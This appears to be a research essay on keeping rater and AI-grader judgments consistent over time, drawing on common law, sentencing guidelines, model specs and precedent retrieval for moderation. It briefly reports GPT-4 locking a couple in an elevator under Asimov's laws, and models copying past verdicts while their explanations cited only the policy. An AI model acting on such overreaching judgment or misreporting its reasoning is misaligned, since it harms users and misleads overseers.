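| 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | The first judge's cut-off stays for good |
| 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 | It swings between 0.35 and 0.65, unless an unbiased judge ruled first |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | It swings among all three |

These swings don't improve the law on average, because biased judges replace good rules as readily as unbiased judges replace bad ones. The law would improve on average if unbiased judges found it easier to change, perhaps because they are more capable and their colleagues respect them more. Suppose a gap of 0.1 is enough for them to act. In the middle row, they would replace 0.35 or 0.65 with 0.50, and the biased judges would leave it there because their preferred rules are only 0.15 away. A few unbiased judges would eventually be enough to settle the law at 0.50. In the bottom row, biased judges would still replace the 0.50 rule.

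Distinguishing gives better results. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer 2006; final version 2007) uses the example of dog bites, where whether the owner should pay depends on both the dog's aggressiveness and how crowded the place is. The first judge sets a cut-off based only on aggressiveness. A later judge has to keep that cut-off but can add that the owner of a gentle dog must pay for a bite in a playground, or that the owner of a fierce one need not pay for a bite in an empty forest.

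With a cut-off of 0.5, the original rule gives the wrong answer in 25 percent of situations. An unbiased judge who adds the location reduces this to 12.5 percent. A judge who favours owners, and would have chosen a cut-off of 0.7, still reduces it to 14.5 percent. Almost all of that improvement comes from fewer mistakes against owners, which fall from 12.5 percent of situations to 2.25 percent, while mistakes in their favour hardly change.

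Over many possible sequences of judges, opposite biases cancel out and the extra information remains. Distinguishing therefore improves the law on average, as long as it takes little enough effort that judges will do it. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the Cardozo Theorem, after a judge who thought that his colleagues' eccentricities balanced one another. They also find that some disagreement helps, because judges who all agree may leave a crude rule unchanged.

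It can still go wrong in a particular case. If the first judge makes every owner pay, an equally extreme judge on the other side can add a condition that excuses nearly all of them, which amounts to overruling. The result also assumes that judges dislike every mistake, including those that help the side they favour, that there is a correct answer, and that the new condition is relevant to it.

Suppose a policy panel's precedent forbids stating the lethal dose of any drug. A new panel that finds this too strict could overrule it, and a stricter panel could later restore it. The new panel could instead distinguish the precedent, keeping the general rule but allowing the information when the user describes a clinical setting. Later panels could then adjust the exception and would have less reason to reverse the whole rule. But raters would have another condition to check, and some users will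 lie about working in a clinical setting.

### Early mistakes and late arrivals

Gennaioli and Shleifer warn that a rule that begins badly can stay bad despite many refinements, because later judges who distinguish new cases still have to build on the first cut-off. A company's earliest raters may know the least about the product. If every later cohort learns to match them, their mistakes will last, even if the cohorts agree closely.

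Consistency can also deprive later groups of a say. If a company settles what counts as an insult and then starts hiring raters in a new country, it may ask them to reproduce judgments that nobody from their country helped to make. The model of mutual respect gives them little reason to accept this, since a standard that suits two older factions could be far from anything a third would have agreed to.

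Defenders of precedent have some good replies. One is that if newcomers could discard earlier judgments, the next cohort could discard theirs. The law professor Kozel suggests in *Respect For Precedent Creates Stability At High Court* that even getting a decision wrong can have virtues. Gennaioli and Shleifer similarly allow that a bad but stable rule may be preferable to a changeable one that is no better on average, because the stable rule is predictable and treats people equally.

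Predictability probably matters less for chatbots than for courts. Few users know a chatbot's norms well enough to plan around them, although businesses that build products on a model may. Equal treatment matters more, since two people who ask the same question shouldn't get different answers because different raters were working when the company collected its data.

These replies are convincing reasons for individual raters and panels to apply the current norm even when they disagree with it, but much weaker reasons for making the norm hard to revisit. A company can require raters to follow the rule on lethal doses and still give them a way to report that the rule is wrong.

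### Changing a norm on purpose

To tell a legitimate change of norm from drift, a company needs an authorized body to make the change, give its reasons, record the date and have the affected cases judged again.

The authorized body should be larger than an ordinary panel, which can easily represent a minority view. It should also hear from groups that joined the pool after the company adopted the old norm, since they had no part in that decision.

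In its reasons, the body should say whether it is replacing the old rule or adding a condition to it. If members agree on the result but not on the reasons for it, the record should show how they voted on each condition. Otherwise later panels may extend a reason that most members rejected.

Recording the date a new rule takes effect helps the company interpret changes in the raters' verdicts. If raters begin to allow information about lethal doses in clinical settings the week after that date, they are following the rule. If they began a month earlier, their standard had already drifted, and the company may have merely approved the result.

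Rejudging matters especially for AI, because the company's next reward model would otherwise be trained on judgments made under both the old norm and the new one. If 600 of 10,000 stored comparisons involve lethal doses, the company can remove those 600 or have raters judge them again. It also has to update the expected verdicts on any anchor items the new norm affects, or it will mark raters down for applying the new norm correctly.

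A company could do all of this and still adopt a bad norm. But there would be a record of who chose it and why, and a later body could reverse it by the same procedure.

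## Do written rules make different raters judge alike?

A company that asks raters for their own opinions of an answer should expect the results to change when raters with different views join. If it instead asks whether the answer breaks a rule, the rule has to be clear enough that a new rater reaches the same verdict as the person who left.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. They urge anyone who collects labels to choose one openly, because otherwise the labels reflect neither the range of opinion nor a single standard. To show the difference, they randomly assigned people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

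| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa can be read like Cohen's kappa but allows any number of raters. The 74 percent agreement is only modestly higher than the roughly 67 percent expected if raters had labelled at random at the group's overall rate. Chance agreement is that high because one of the two labels was much more common than the other.

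Raters given only a short definition were no more consistent than those who gave their own opinions. Within each group, raters also disagreed about much the same posts, so those with the definition were probably relying on their own views. A company that gives raters only a sentence or two about avoiding harm may therefore be collecting their opinions when it believes they are applying a standard.

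Detailed guidelines seem to protect well against turnover. If similar people had replaced half of that group and read the same guidelines, the labels would probably have changed little. But the raters answered a yes-or-no question on a single topic, and the experiment did not include a later cohort. Guidelines also have gaps, where raters have to use their own judgment. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a 2021 leak that Röttger and colleagues mention.

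### A list of facts or a verdict

One way to make a rule easier to apply is to break it into factual questions. For example, raters might record whether a comment contains obscene language, and a program could then determine whether the comment breaks the forum's policy. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking raters directly if the policy was broken.

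The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 people judged each item under each of two sets of instructions. Some people did not see the code and only recorded which features were present, and the researchers counted a violation if any of the three prohibited features was recorded. Others read the code, decided whether the item violated it and then ticked the features that justified their decision.

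Under all four codes, the answers of people who recorded facts implied more violations than the verdicts of people who judged violations directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. People who gave verdicts were also less likely to tick 11 of the 12 individual features, so the gap probably doesn't come only from counting a yes to any of three questions as a violation. Telling the people who recorded facts about the setting, such as an office or school, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they are accusing someone of breaking a rule, because a mistaken accusation can do harm.

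Models trained on the two kinds of label differed in the same way. Those trained on factual labels wrongly predicted violations more often, and they lost about as much accuracy as they would have from discarding at least half of the training data. So a company that replaces a verdict with a checklist could make its model harsher even if the rule and the raters stay the same. If it redesigns the form just as a new cohort arrives, it may mistake the effect of the form for a difference between cohorts.

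The comments are the closest of the four to chatbot replies, and the instructions made a significant difference to only 3.5 percent of them, compared with 37.8 percent of meals. Balagopalan and colleagues also point out that both kinds of instruction in the hate-speech experiment ask whether a post is hateful, which they would call a factual question. Detailed guidelines could therefore make raters agree closely on a harsher standard than the same people would apply if a company asked them whether a post was a violation.

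### A grid for prison sentences

Neither experiment lasted long enough for raters to leave. The record of federal sentencing in the United States is much longer, and both the judges and the legal force of the rules changed over that time.

Until the late 1980s, federal judges could choose almost any sentence within broad legal limits. In a 1974 study, 50 judges received identical reports on the same defendants. One defendant's sentence ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine, although some of the variation was probably because judges guessed differently about when parole boards would release people. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which applied to crimes committed after November 1, 1987.

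The Guidelines work rather like a detailed rating form. A judge gives the crime one of 43 offence levels, starting from a base level (4 for trespass, 32 for kidnapping) and adjusting it for details such as the use of a gun. Earlier convictions put the defendant in one of six categories. The level and category together select one of 258 boxes in a table, each containing a narrow range of sentences. The top of the range exceeds the bottom by 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater. A judge who wanted to give a sentence outside the range had to justify the decision, and an appeals court could overturn it.

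*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) examined whether the Guidelines made it matter less which judge a defendant got, using courts that assign cases to judges at random. In 1986 and 1987, the expected difference between two judges was about 17 percent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. From 1988 to 1993, it was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The difference shrank less in months than as a percentage because sentences had become longer.

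Turnover doesn't explain the improvement, because judges who served both before and after the change also came to judge more alike. Among these judges, Anderson and colleagues found that the difference fell from 17 or 18 percent to between 8 and 13 percent.

The Guidelines may not have caused the whole drop in disparity, though. A 1986 law had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, and Anderson and colleagues suspect it contributed substantially. The sharpest drop came among cases filed in 1988 and 1989, and judges applied the Guidelines in only about half of those. The researchers also measured the sentences judges announced rather than the time people served. Parole boards had their own guidelines before 1987 and may already have been evening out time served.

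### When the rules became advisory

In January 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that binding Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. Two decisions in December 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, gave judges more freedom to depart from the recommended range.

Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, estimated how much a defendant's outcome changes if the judge is one standard deviation harsher or more lenient than the courthouse average. Yang excluded courthouses where case assignment did not look random, which left about 270,000 cases. The last column of the table covers sentences below the guideline range, excluding those a prosecutor requested in return for the defendant's help with another case.

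| Period | Status of the Guidelines | Extra months from a harsher judge | The same, without mandatory minimums | Extra chance of a below-range sentence from a lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | Binding | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005 | Binding, with stricter review | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
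| December 2007 to September 2009 | Advisory, with weaker review | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

*Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), the published version of the working paper, uses a sample of almost 400,000 defendants and concludes that disparities have doubled since the Guidelines became advisory. The working paper's figures on sentence length support a weaker claim. The gap between judges doubled from the first period to the last, but half of the increase came before *Booker*, while the Guidelines were still binding. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the gap was about as large just before *Booker* as in the last period.

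The figures on below-range sentences are better evidence that binding rules matter. Differences between judges narrowed when appeals courts reviewed departures more strictly, then more than doubled after the Guidelines became advisory.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the gap. Ryan Scott's study of ten Boston judges measured it as the share of variation in sentences that the judge's identity could explain. Yang objects that this share is hard to translate into months, and that several of Scott's models were not statistically significant. A later report, described by the legal news service Law360, included sentences up to 2017 and found that judges had moved further apart in most of the cities it covered, though they had moved closer together in Oklahoma City.

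### Judges who never worked under binding rules

Judges appointed after *Booker* had never had to follow the Guidelines. Yang compared them with earlier appointees in the same courthouses with similar cases. The newer judges were 4.6 percentage points more likely to go below the range without a prosecutor's request, and 2.4 points more likely to go above it. They kept to the range less often, but their sentences were not significantly longer or shorter on average.

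Yang's explanation is that judges who had worked under binding Guidelines remained anchored to them. The newcomers also differed from earlier appointees of the same president, George W. Bush, so the president's choice of judges doesn't easily explain the result. Their inexperience might explain some of it, because they were all still fairly new to the bench when the data end in 2009.

Another of Yang's findings fits the theory poorly. Judges appointed before the Guidelines existed had started with almost complete freedom, yet they were less likely than other judges to sentence below the range. But an earlier study that Yang cites found that such judges departed from the Guidelines more often.

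If anchoring is real, a company could easily underestimate the effect of turning a strict guideline into advice. Its current raters might keep following the guideline out of habit, so the change would seem harmless until new raters replaced them.

Newer judges may also have treated defendants less equally. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) found that black defendants received two months more in prison relative to white defendants after *Booker*, and that racial disparities were greater among judges appointed after the decision. Another study, summarized in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013), traced cases from arrest to sentence and found no evidence that racial disparity had increased. It criticizes other research for failing to separate the effects of *Booker* from trends already under way. The same concern reasonably applies to the gap in sentence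 lengths, which was growing before the decision.

### Where the discretion went

Many critics argue that the Guidelines moved discretion from judges to prosecutors, and Anderson and colleagues largely accept this. When a table converts facts into a sentence, the people who establish the facts gain power over the result. For example, an undercover agent who decides how much of a drug to buy helps determine how long the seller spends in prison.

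Prosecutors also decided whether to request a lower sentence for a defendant who had helped them. In 1994, judges granted these reductions in 8.5 percent of cases in Connecticut and 49.3 percent in eastern Pennsylvania. Uniform rules for judges could not correct that difference and left judges less room to compensate for it.

Prosecutors may cause some of the apparent differences between judges. Leaving out cases with mandatory minimums reduces the gaps in Yang's table by a fifth to a half. Yang suspects that prosecutors decide whether to bring charges that carry a minimum partly based on which judge has the case.

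The size of these effects depends on features of the criminal courts that AI companies lack, such as plea bargains. But a detailed rule about chatbot answers would probably also shift discretion to people other than the raters. Suppose a guideline allows information about lethal drug doses only if the user is a clinician, and someone else labels the users before the raters see the conversations. Even if the raters applied the guideline in perfect agreement, their verdicts would still depend on who labelled the users and who chose which conversations to send for review.

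### Constitutions and specifications

AI companies also write general standards for their models. Anthropic calls its standards a constitution. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used the original version in 2022. A model criticized and revised its own answers, then a model judged which of two answers was better. Each time, the model applied one principle drawn at random from a list. One principle favoured the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

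When two principles conflicted, a random draw decided which one applied. Over thousands of comparisons the draws would average out, and the model would learn a compromise that nobody had written down.

He and his colleagues also argue that some principles in such lists are too vague to follow, such as choosing the "most worthwhile" response. They add that the drafters leave no record of what they meant, whereas lawmakers usually do. Even a specific rule can be ambiguous in practice. The researchers told GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator when they wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic.

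OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It resolves some conflicts through a chain of command. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes a version in which OpenAI's platform-level rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. This order settles what to do when a user asks for something the developer has forbidden, but not what to do when two platform-level rules conflict.

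OpenAI revises the document to fill gaps. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises and what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate with teenagers. It also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits and removed guidance written for older models.

He and colleagues propose two ways to make written rules less ambiguous. A company can rewrite a rule until a panel of interpreters agrees more often about what it requires, as government agencies do when they turn a vague law into detailed regulations. It can also tell the interpreters how to read the rule, as some judges keep to the literal text and others look to its purpose. Both methods significantly reduced disagreement when the researchers tested them on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

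However, agreement alone doesn't show that a rule is good. Raters would agree almost perfectly about a ban on mentioning any drug dose, but the ban would stop a chatbot from helping nurses with doses. A company can also add decided cases to a rule, which may clarify it without making it as crude as that ban.

### Three AI graders read the same document

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI graders apply a long standard the same way. The researchers generated hundreds of thousands of requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs.

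The researchers collected answers from five OpenAI models. They then gave three AI graders the whole Model Spec and asked them whether each answer complied with it. The graders were Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table covers 5,000 answers and counts an answer as flagged if a grader called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Graders | Answers each flagged | Agreement | Highest agreement possible at those rates |
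|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 | 48.1%, 35.5% | 67.5% | 87.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.1%, 36.5% | 72.4% | 88.4% |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5%, 36.5% | 76.8% | 99.0% |

Two graders that differed only in strictness would agree as often as the last column shows, but all three pairs fell well short of that. Gemini and o3 were almost equally strict, yet they disagreed about nearly a quarter of the answers.

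Fleiss' kappa was 0.42 for the three AI graders, compared with 0.78 for the people who used detailed guidelines on hate speech. The AI graders had a much longer document and requests designed to be difficult, so the difference doesn't show that they are less consistent than people.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. The o3 grader found no false statements and passed the answer, while Claude flagged the omissions as a breach of the Spec's accuracy requirement. When a user asked how banks assess the risk of a loan, Claude passed the answer, but o3 flagged the lack of a financial-advice disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most to different interpretations of the Spec rather than to mistakes.

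They also found places where the Spec itself seemed flawed. It requires models to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid helping with certain harms, and some requests make it hard to do both. In other cases it lacked guidance. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe. The graders passed every answer, so the Spec gave them no basis for preferring the more useful ones.

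Zhang and colleagues treat a request as a likely sign of a problem in the Spec if all five models' answers fail. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, this happened 9.7 percent of the time when graders decided by majority vote, and 49.4 percent of the time when one grader's objection was enough to fail an answer. A company using this method would need to use the same voting rule each year to compare results across years. The study predates the August 2026 revision of the Spec, which may have fixed some of these problems.

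### When a company replaces its AI grader

A company can use the same AI model with the same instructions as a grader for years, although the verdicts may still vary a little from one run to the next. But new models appear often, and companies withdraw old ones. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new releases for developers and directs them to a separate page of upcoming withdrawals. A company that rents its grader from another firm may have to replace it even if it would rather keep it.

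When one model does all the grading, replacing it is like replacing every rater on the same day, so the whole difference between the two models enters the data at once. If a company had replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with o3 as the grader of the answers that Zhang and colleagues used, even with the Spec unchanged, the share flagged would have fallen from 48 to 36 percent and about a third of the verdicts would have changed.

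Those two graders came from different companies, and successive versions of one model may be more alike. But even closely related models sometimes behave quite differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured a value. After removing near-duplicates, they had 21,953 requests on which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least three points apart, and 9,245 for Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet. These are small fractions of more than 410,000 requests, and a separate safety filter on Opus caused some of the differences. The differences are also in the models' own answers rather than their grading, and Zhang and colleagues did not have a grader and its successor judge the same answers.

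Such a test should be much easier with AI graders than with human raters, who may be impossible to find a year later. A company can store an old model and run it again, and a new model can regrade everything the old one graded.

Comparing the new grader with the old one only shows where they differ. If the new grader flags 12 percent fewer answers, the company still has to decide which grader applied the rule correctly. If it asks human raters to decide, the choice of grader could depend on who is in the pool that month.

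## Does consulting earlier cases make raters more consistent?

A company that replaces its raters can give the new ones the old raters' decisions along with the written rules. In the fullest version of this idea, the company stores each judged answer with its verdict and the reason for it. When a new answer comes in, a program retrieves the most similar cases, and the rater either follows them or names a difference that justifies departing from them. Staff at Meta's Oversight Board already look up relevant earlier decisions, but a program could do it for every rating. AI graders can read the stored cases too, so the collection could stay in use after both the raters and the models are replaced.

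In the main study with people, consulting earlier cases brought new verdicts closer to old ones, but mostly because the method did not leave the final decision to the raters. Results for AI models are mixed, and hardly anyone has tested the role of reasons.

### From old cases to a verdict

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a simple version that they had first circulated in 2023. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then compares the new text's list with those of the stored cases and retrieves the 15 closest cases.

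A person or a language model then reads each retrieved case and its past decision, and marks the case as either a precedent or not applicable. They don't have to say why, because Chen and Zhang thought writing out an argument for every case would take too much work.

Finally, the program counts the decisions in the cases marked as precedents, and the most common decision becomes the verdict. If a rater marks six precedents and four of them led to removal, the new comment is removed. If there is a tie, the program uses the decision from the closest case. The precedents are binding, since the rater chooses which ones apply but can't overrule the count.

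### How well new raters matched old decisions

Chen and Zhang used two tasks. In one, people decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the moderators' decision. In the other, people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating from an earlier group of similar people, rounded to a whole number.

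The researchers recruited 35 people who frequented the Reddit communities and 60 from the survey platform Prolific. Some worked with retrieved cases and others with written rules, which were either the communities' own guidelines or a list adapted from the earlier toxicity raters' instructions. A version of GPT-4 did the same tasks with cases and with rules. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate the verdicts were with binding cases than with rules.

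| Group whose decisions were the target | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had been targets of toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole (users judge each other's conflicts) | 3.3 | 10.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant except those for r/AmItheAsshole, but the samples were small. Each person judged ten items, and the researchers aimed for three people per batch under each method. The figure for people in r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments.

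Participants who worked with cases also made their own final decision, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had marked. In the four groups with significant gains, these final decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. People could apparently recognize similar cases, but seeing the old outcomes didn't reliably lead them to the same outcome, as with appeals judges and their precedents.

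The pattern was the opposite in r/AmItheAsshole. When people read earlier cases but were free to ignore them, their decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on rules, while binding precedents added only 3.3 points. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community tolerates ambiguous posts, which may leave less for precedents to clarify. That doesn't explain why nonbinding cases helped so much. A company would have to test both binding and nonbinding precedents on its own raters before making them binding.

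### Cases alongside detailed rules

Companies are more likely to use cases together with rules than instead of them. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested what cases add to rules. Two models, Jev and Laya, which read text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written reply, had to identify which rule, if any, a post broke. They received the written rules either alone or with the five most similar past decisions.

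| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider Reddit test | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Consulting earlier cases helped Jev every time. It made little difference to Laya on Reddit, and although it helped Laya name the right part of Facebook's policy, Laya remained poor at this. Half of the Reddit comments broke no rule, so a program that always answered "no violation" would score 50 percent. On the wider Reddit test, Jev with cases scored only slightly higher than 50 percent.

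*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared written policy with past decisions as guidance for judging posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best selection of examples. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were harmful with the share of harmful posts the model found. Using examples took about three times as much money and time. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

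Differences in the written rules may explain why Chen and Zhang found large gains from cases while Majumdar and colleagues found none. Reddit guidelines are often short and leave out much of what moderators know. The Bluesky policy ran to about 3,000 words and included detailed enforcement rules, which on their own improved the models' scores. Cases probably help most where nobody has written down what experienced raters do. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

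### Two precedents that point opposite ways

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how much of a certain heart drug would kill a character, and the chatbot answers. A rater has to decide whether the answer breaks the company's policy. The program retrieves two earlier cases:

- A nurse asked for the lethal dose of the same drug. The raters allowed the answer.
- A novelist asked how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products. The raters condemned the answer.

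The new request resembles the nurse's in the information it asks for and the other novelist's in its purpose. Suppose the nurse's case differs from the new one by 0.1 in information and 0.8 in purpose, and the gas case differs by 0.6 in information and 0.1 in purpose. If w is the weight on information, the distances are

nurse: 0.1w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.7w

gas: 0.6w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.5w

| Weight on information | Distance to the nurse's case | Distance to the gas case | Verdict of the closest case |
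|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.35 | Violation |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.45 | Allowed |

The verdict flips when the weight passes about 58 percent. Under Chen and Zhang's method, a rater who marks both cases as precedents will get the same verdict as a rater who marks neither. Marking both produces one vote each way, while marking neither leaves all the retrieved cases tied with no votes. In either situation, the closest case determines the verdict.

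In a real embedding model, the weights given to information and purpose come from training, and nobody sets them explicitly. A company that replaced its embedding model could therefore change verdicts like this one even if its raters, rules and stored cases stayed the same.

Retrieval can also vary from one run to the next. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, in which a language model extracts the main points of each post before the system retrieves similar cases. When the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the points five times per post, the set of five closest cases changed for about 12 percent of safe posts and 8 percent of unsafe ones. With a model they had trained for this step, the system always retrieved the same five.

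The reasons behind the two precedents would help the rater more than the distances. If the raters allowed the nurse's answer because nurses need to know dangerous doses, that reason doesn't cover a novelist. If they condemned the other answer because readers could follow the instructions at home, the rater has to ask whether readers could also do that with a dose of heart medicine. The rater might reasonably conclude that neither precedent settles the matter and send it to a policy panel. Lu and colleagues' system does something like this, referring a post to a person when no stored case is similar enough.

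### Building a collection

Chen and Zhang drew their precedents at random from existing decisions. A company with a new product may have few decisions to draw on, and those may all concern the same sort of question. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose building a collection deliberately. They began with legal advice.

The researchers gathered 33 questions that someone might ask a chatbot, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what its legal strategy should cover. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which of five kinds of reply would be appropriate, ranging from a refusal to a specific answer that cites laws. The experts also named the facts that would change their minds. The researchers call these facts dimensions. For the game company, the dimensions included whether any players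 were children and whether advertisers also collected data.

GPT-4 then wrote variations that changed one dimension at a time. For example, the advertisers collect no data in one version, collect it separately in another, and share it with the company in a third. Members of the public were to rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of reply would be, and to correct variations that made no sense.

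Changing one fact at a time could be very useful to new raters. If people accept a specific answer but reject it when the players are changed to children, a newcomer can see that age mattered even if nobody wrote down a reason. Feng and colleagues carried out only the first part of the plan. They collected the questions, held the workshops and gave examples of the variations, but they reported no ratings from the public and did not test whether the collection makes people or models more consistent.

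### How rules and cases divide the work

In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) uses legal theory to argue that rules need cases to give them a definite meaning. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's less clear whether it covers bicycles, an ambulance or a military truck that the town wants to display as a memorial. Hart thought the words of a rule have a settled core and an uncertain fringe. Each decision about a case in the fringe becomes a precedent, and together the precedents show people what the rule covers.

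Cass Sunstein, who also worked on the study of appeals judges' votes, puts cases first because people who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular case. One person might let the ambulance in because saving lives comes first, and another because the town never meant to ban it. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo thinks such agreements could let AI systems serve people with different values.

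This idea is attractive for a changing pool because newcomers could accept an old verdict without sharing the old raters' values. But it makes the next case harder to decide. If the raters never agreed on why the ambulance could enter, their decision gives little guidance about a private car carrying someone to hospital.

Sunstein recognizes a version of this problem. Any two cases have many similarities and differences, so analogies need a standard for which similarities matter. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, looks for one in the work of Ronald Dworkin, who thought that judges should choose, among the verdicts that fit past decisions, the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Examples alone may mislead, because people in one community bare their heads in prayer to show piety, while people in another cover theirs for the same reason. Caputo concludes that principles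 should guide the choice of analogies and that cases should show what the principles mean in practice.

He proposes that people first choose a principle, such as fairness. A language model would then write situations in which the principle might apply, and the same people would decide which outcomes fit it. When people who chose different principles reach the same verdict, that verdict would become a fixed point for later cases. He does not test this in either of his papers, and he concedes in the 2024 paper that models may mostly produce typical examples, while raters need unusual ones.

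Caputo, who has since begun working with the *Case Repositories* team, also criticizes the paper's use of experts to choose the dimensions, because nobody else has a say in which differences count. He would let a model vary the cases without the experts' guidance. That seems a doubtful improvement, since the model would then choose what to vary, and nobody could question it about its choices as they could a panel of lawyers. It would be simpler to add people from other groups to the workshops.

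### Copying the verdict without the reason

A rater or model that sees an old verdict may simply repeat it. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They showed a model refund, warranty and similar requests that were close calls under the policies of nine companies and agencies. Each request came with three nearly identical past cases, and the researchers changed the recorded decisions in those cases but not the facts.

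In one case, an Airbnb guest requests a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts. When shown three weaker claims, it never approved the refund if they were marked as denied and always approved it if they were marked as approved. One of its explanations for approving cited the rule about amenities and did not mention the past cases, so someone who checked only the explanation would have thought the model was applying the policy.

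Across all the requests, changing the three recorded decisions from denials to approvals raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points. Warning it that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, with their approval rates rising by 11 to 28 points. Three larger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not.

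The cases affected even those three. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing strong claims than after seeing weak ones. A complaint about having only ten minutes of hot water may look trivial next to one about a flat with no water at all.

Correct precedents could also make an AI grader's judgments worse. On 39 requests, three people who had not written them agreed on the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 matched those answers about 20 percentage points less often when a search program supplied similar cases with the right decisions than when it had no cases. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the drop was about 15 points. The researchers wrote the past cases themselves and chose requests that DeepSeek found difficult, so the effect might be smaller with a company's real records. Still, a company shouldn't assume that giving a capable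 AI grader more precedents will improve its judgment.

People may be less likely than the smaller models to copy earlier decisions, since Chen and Zhang's participants often departed from them when they were free to. Paying raters for matching the earlier decisions would probably make them copy more.

Storing reasons doesn't prevent copying if the method doesn't use them. Lu and colleagues keep a written reason with every case, but only the old labels count towards the verdict. They warn that many nearly identical cases can dominate the vote, so one early mistake could have a large influence if the collection contains many copies of it.

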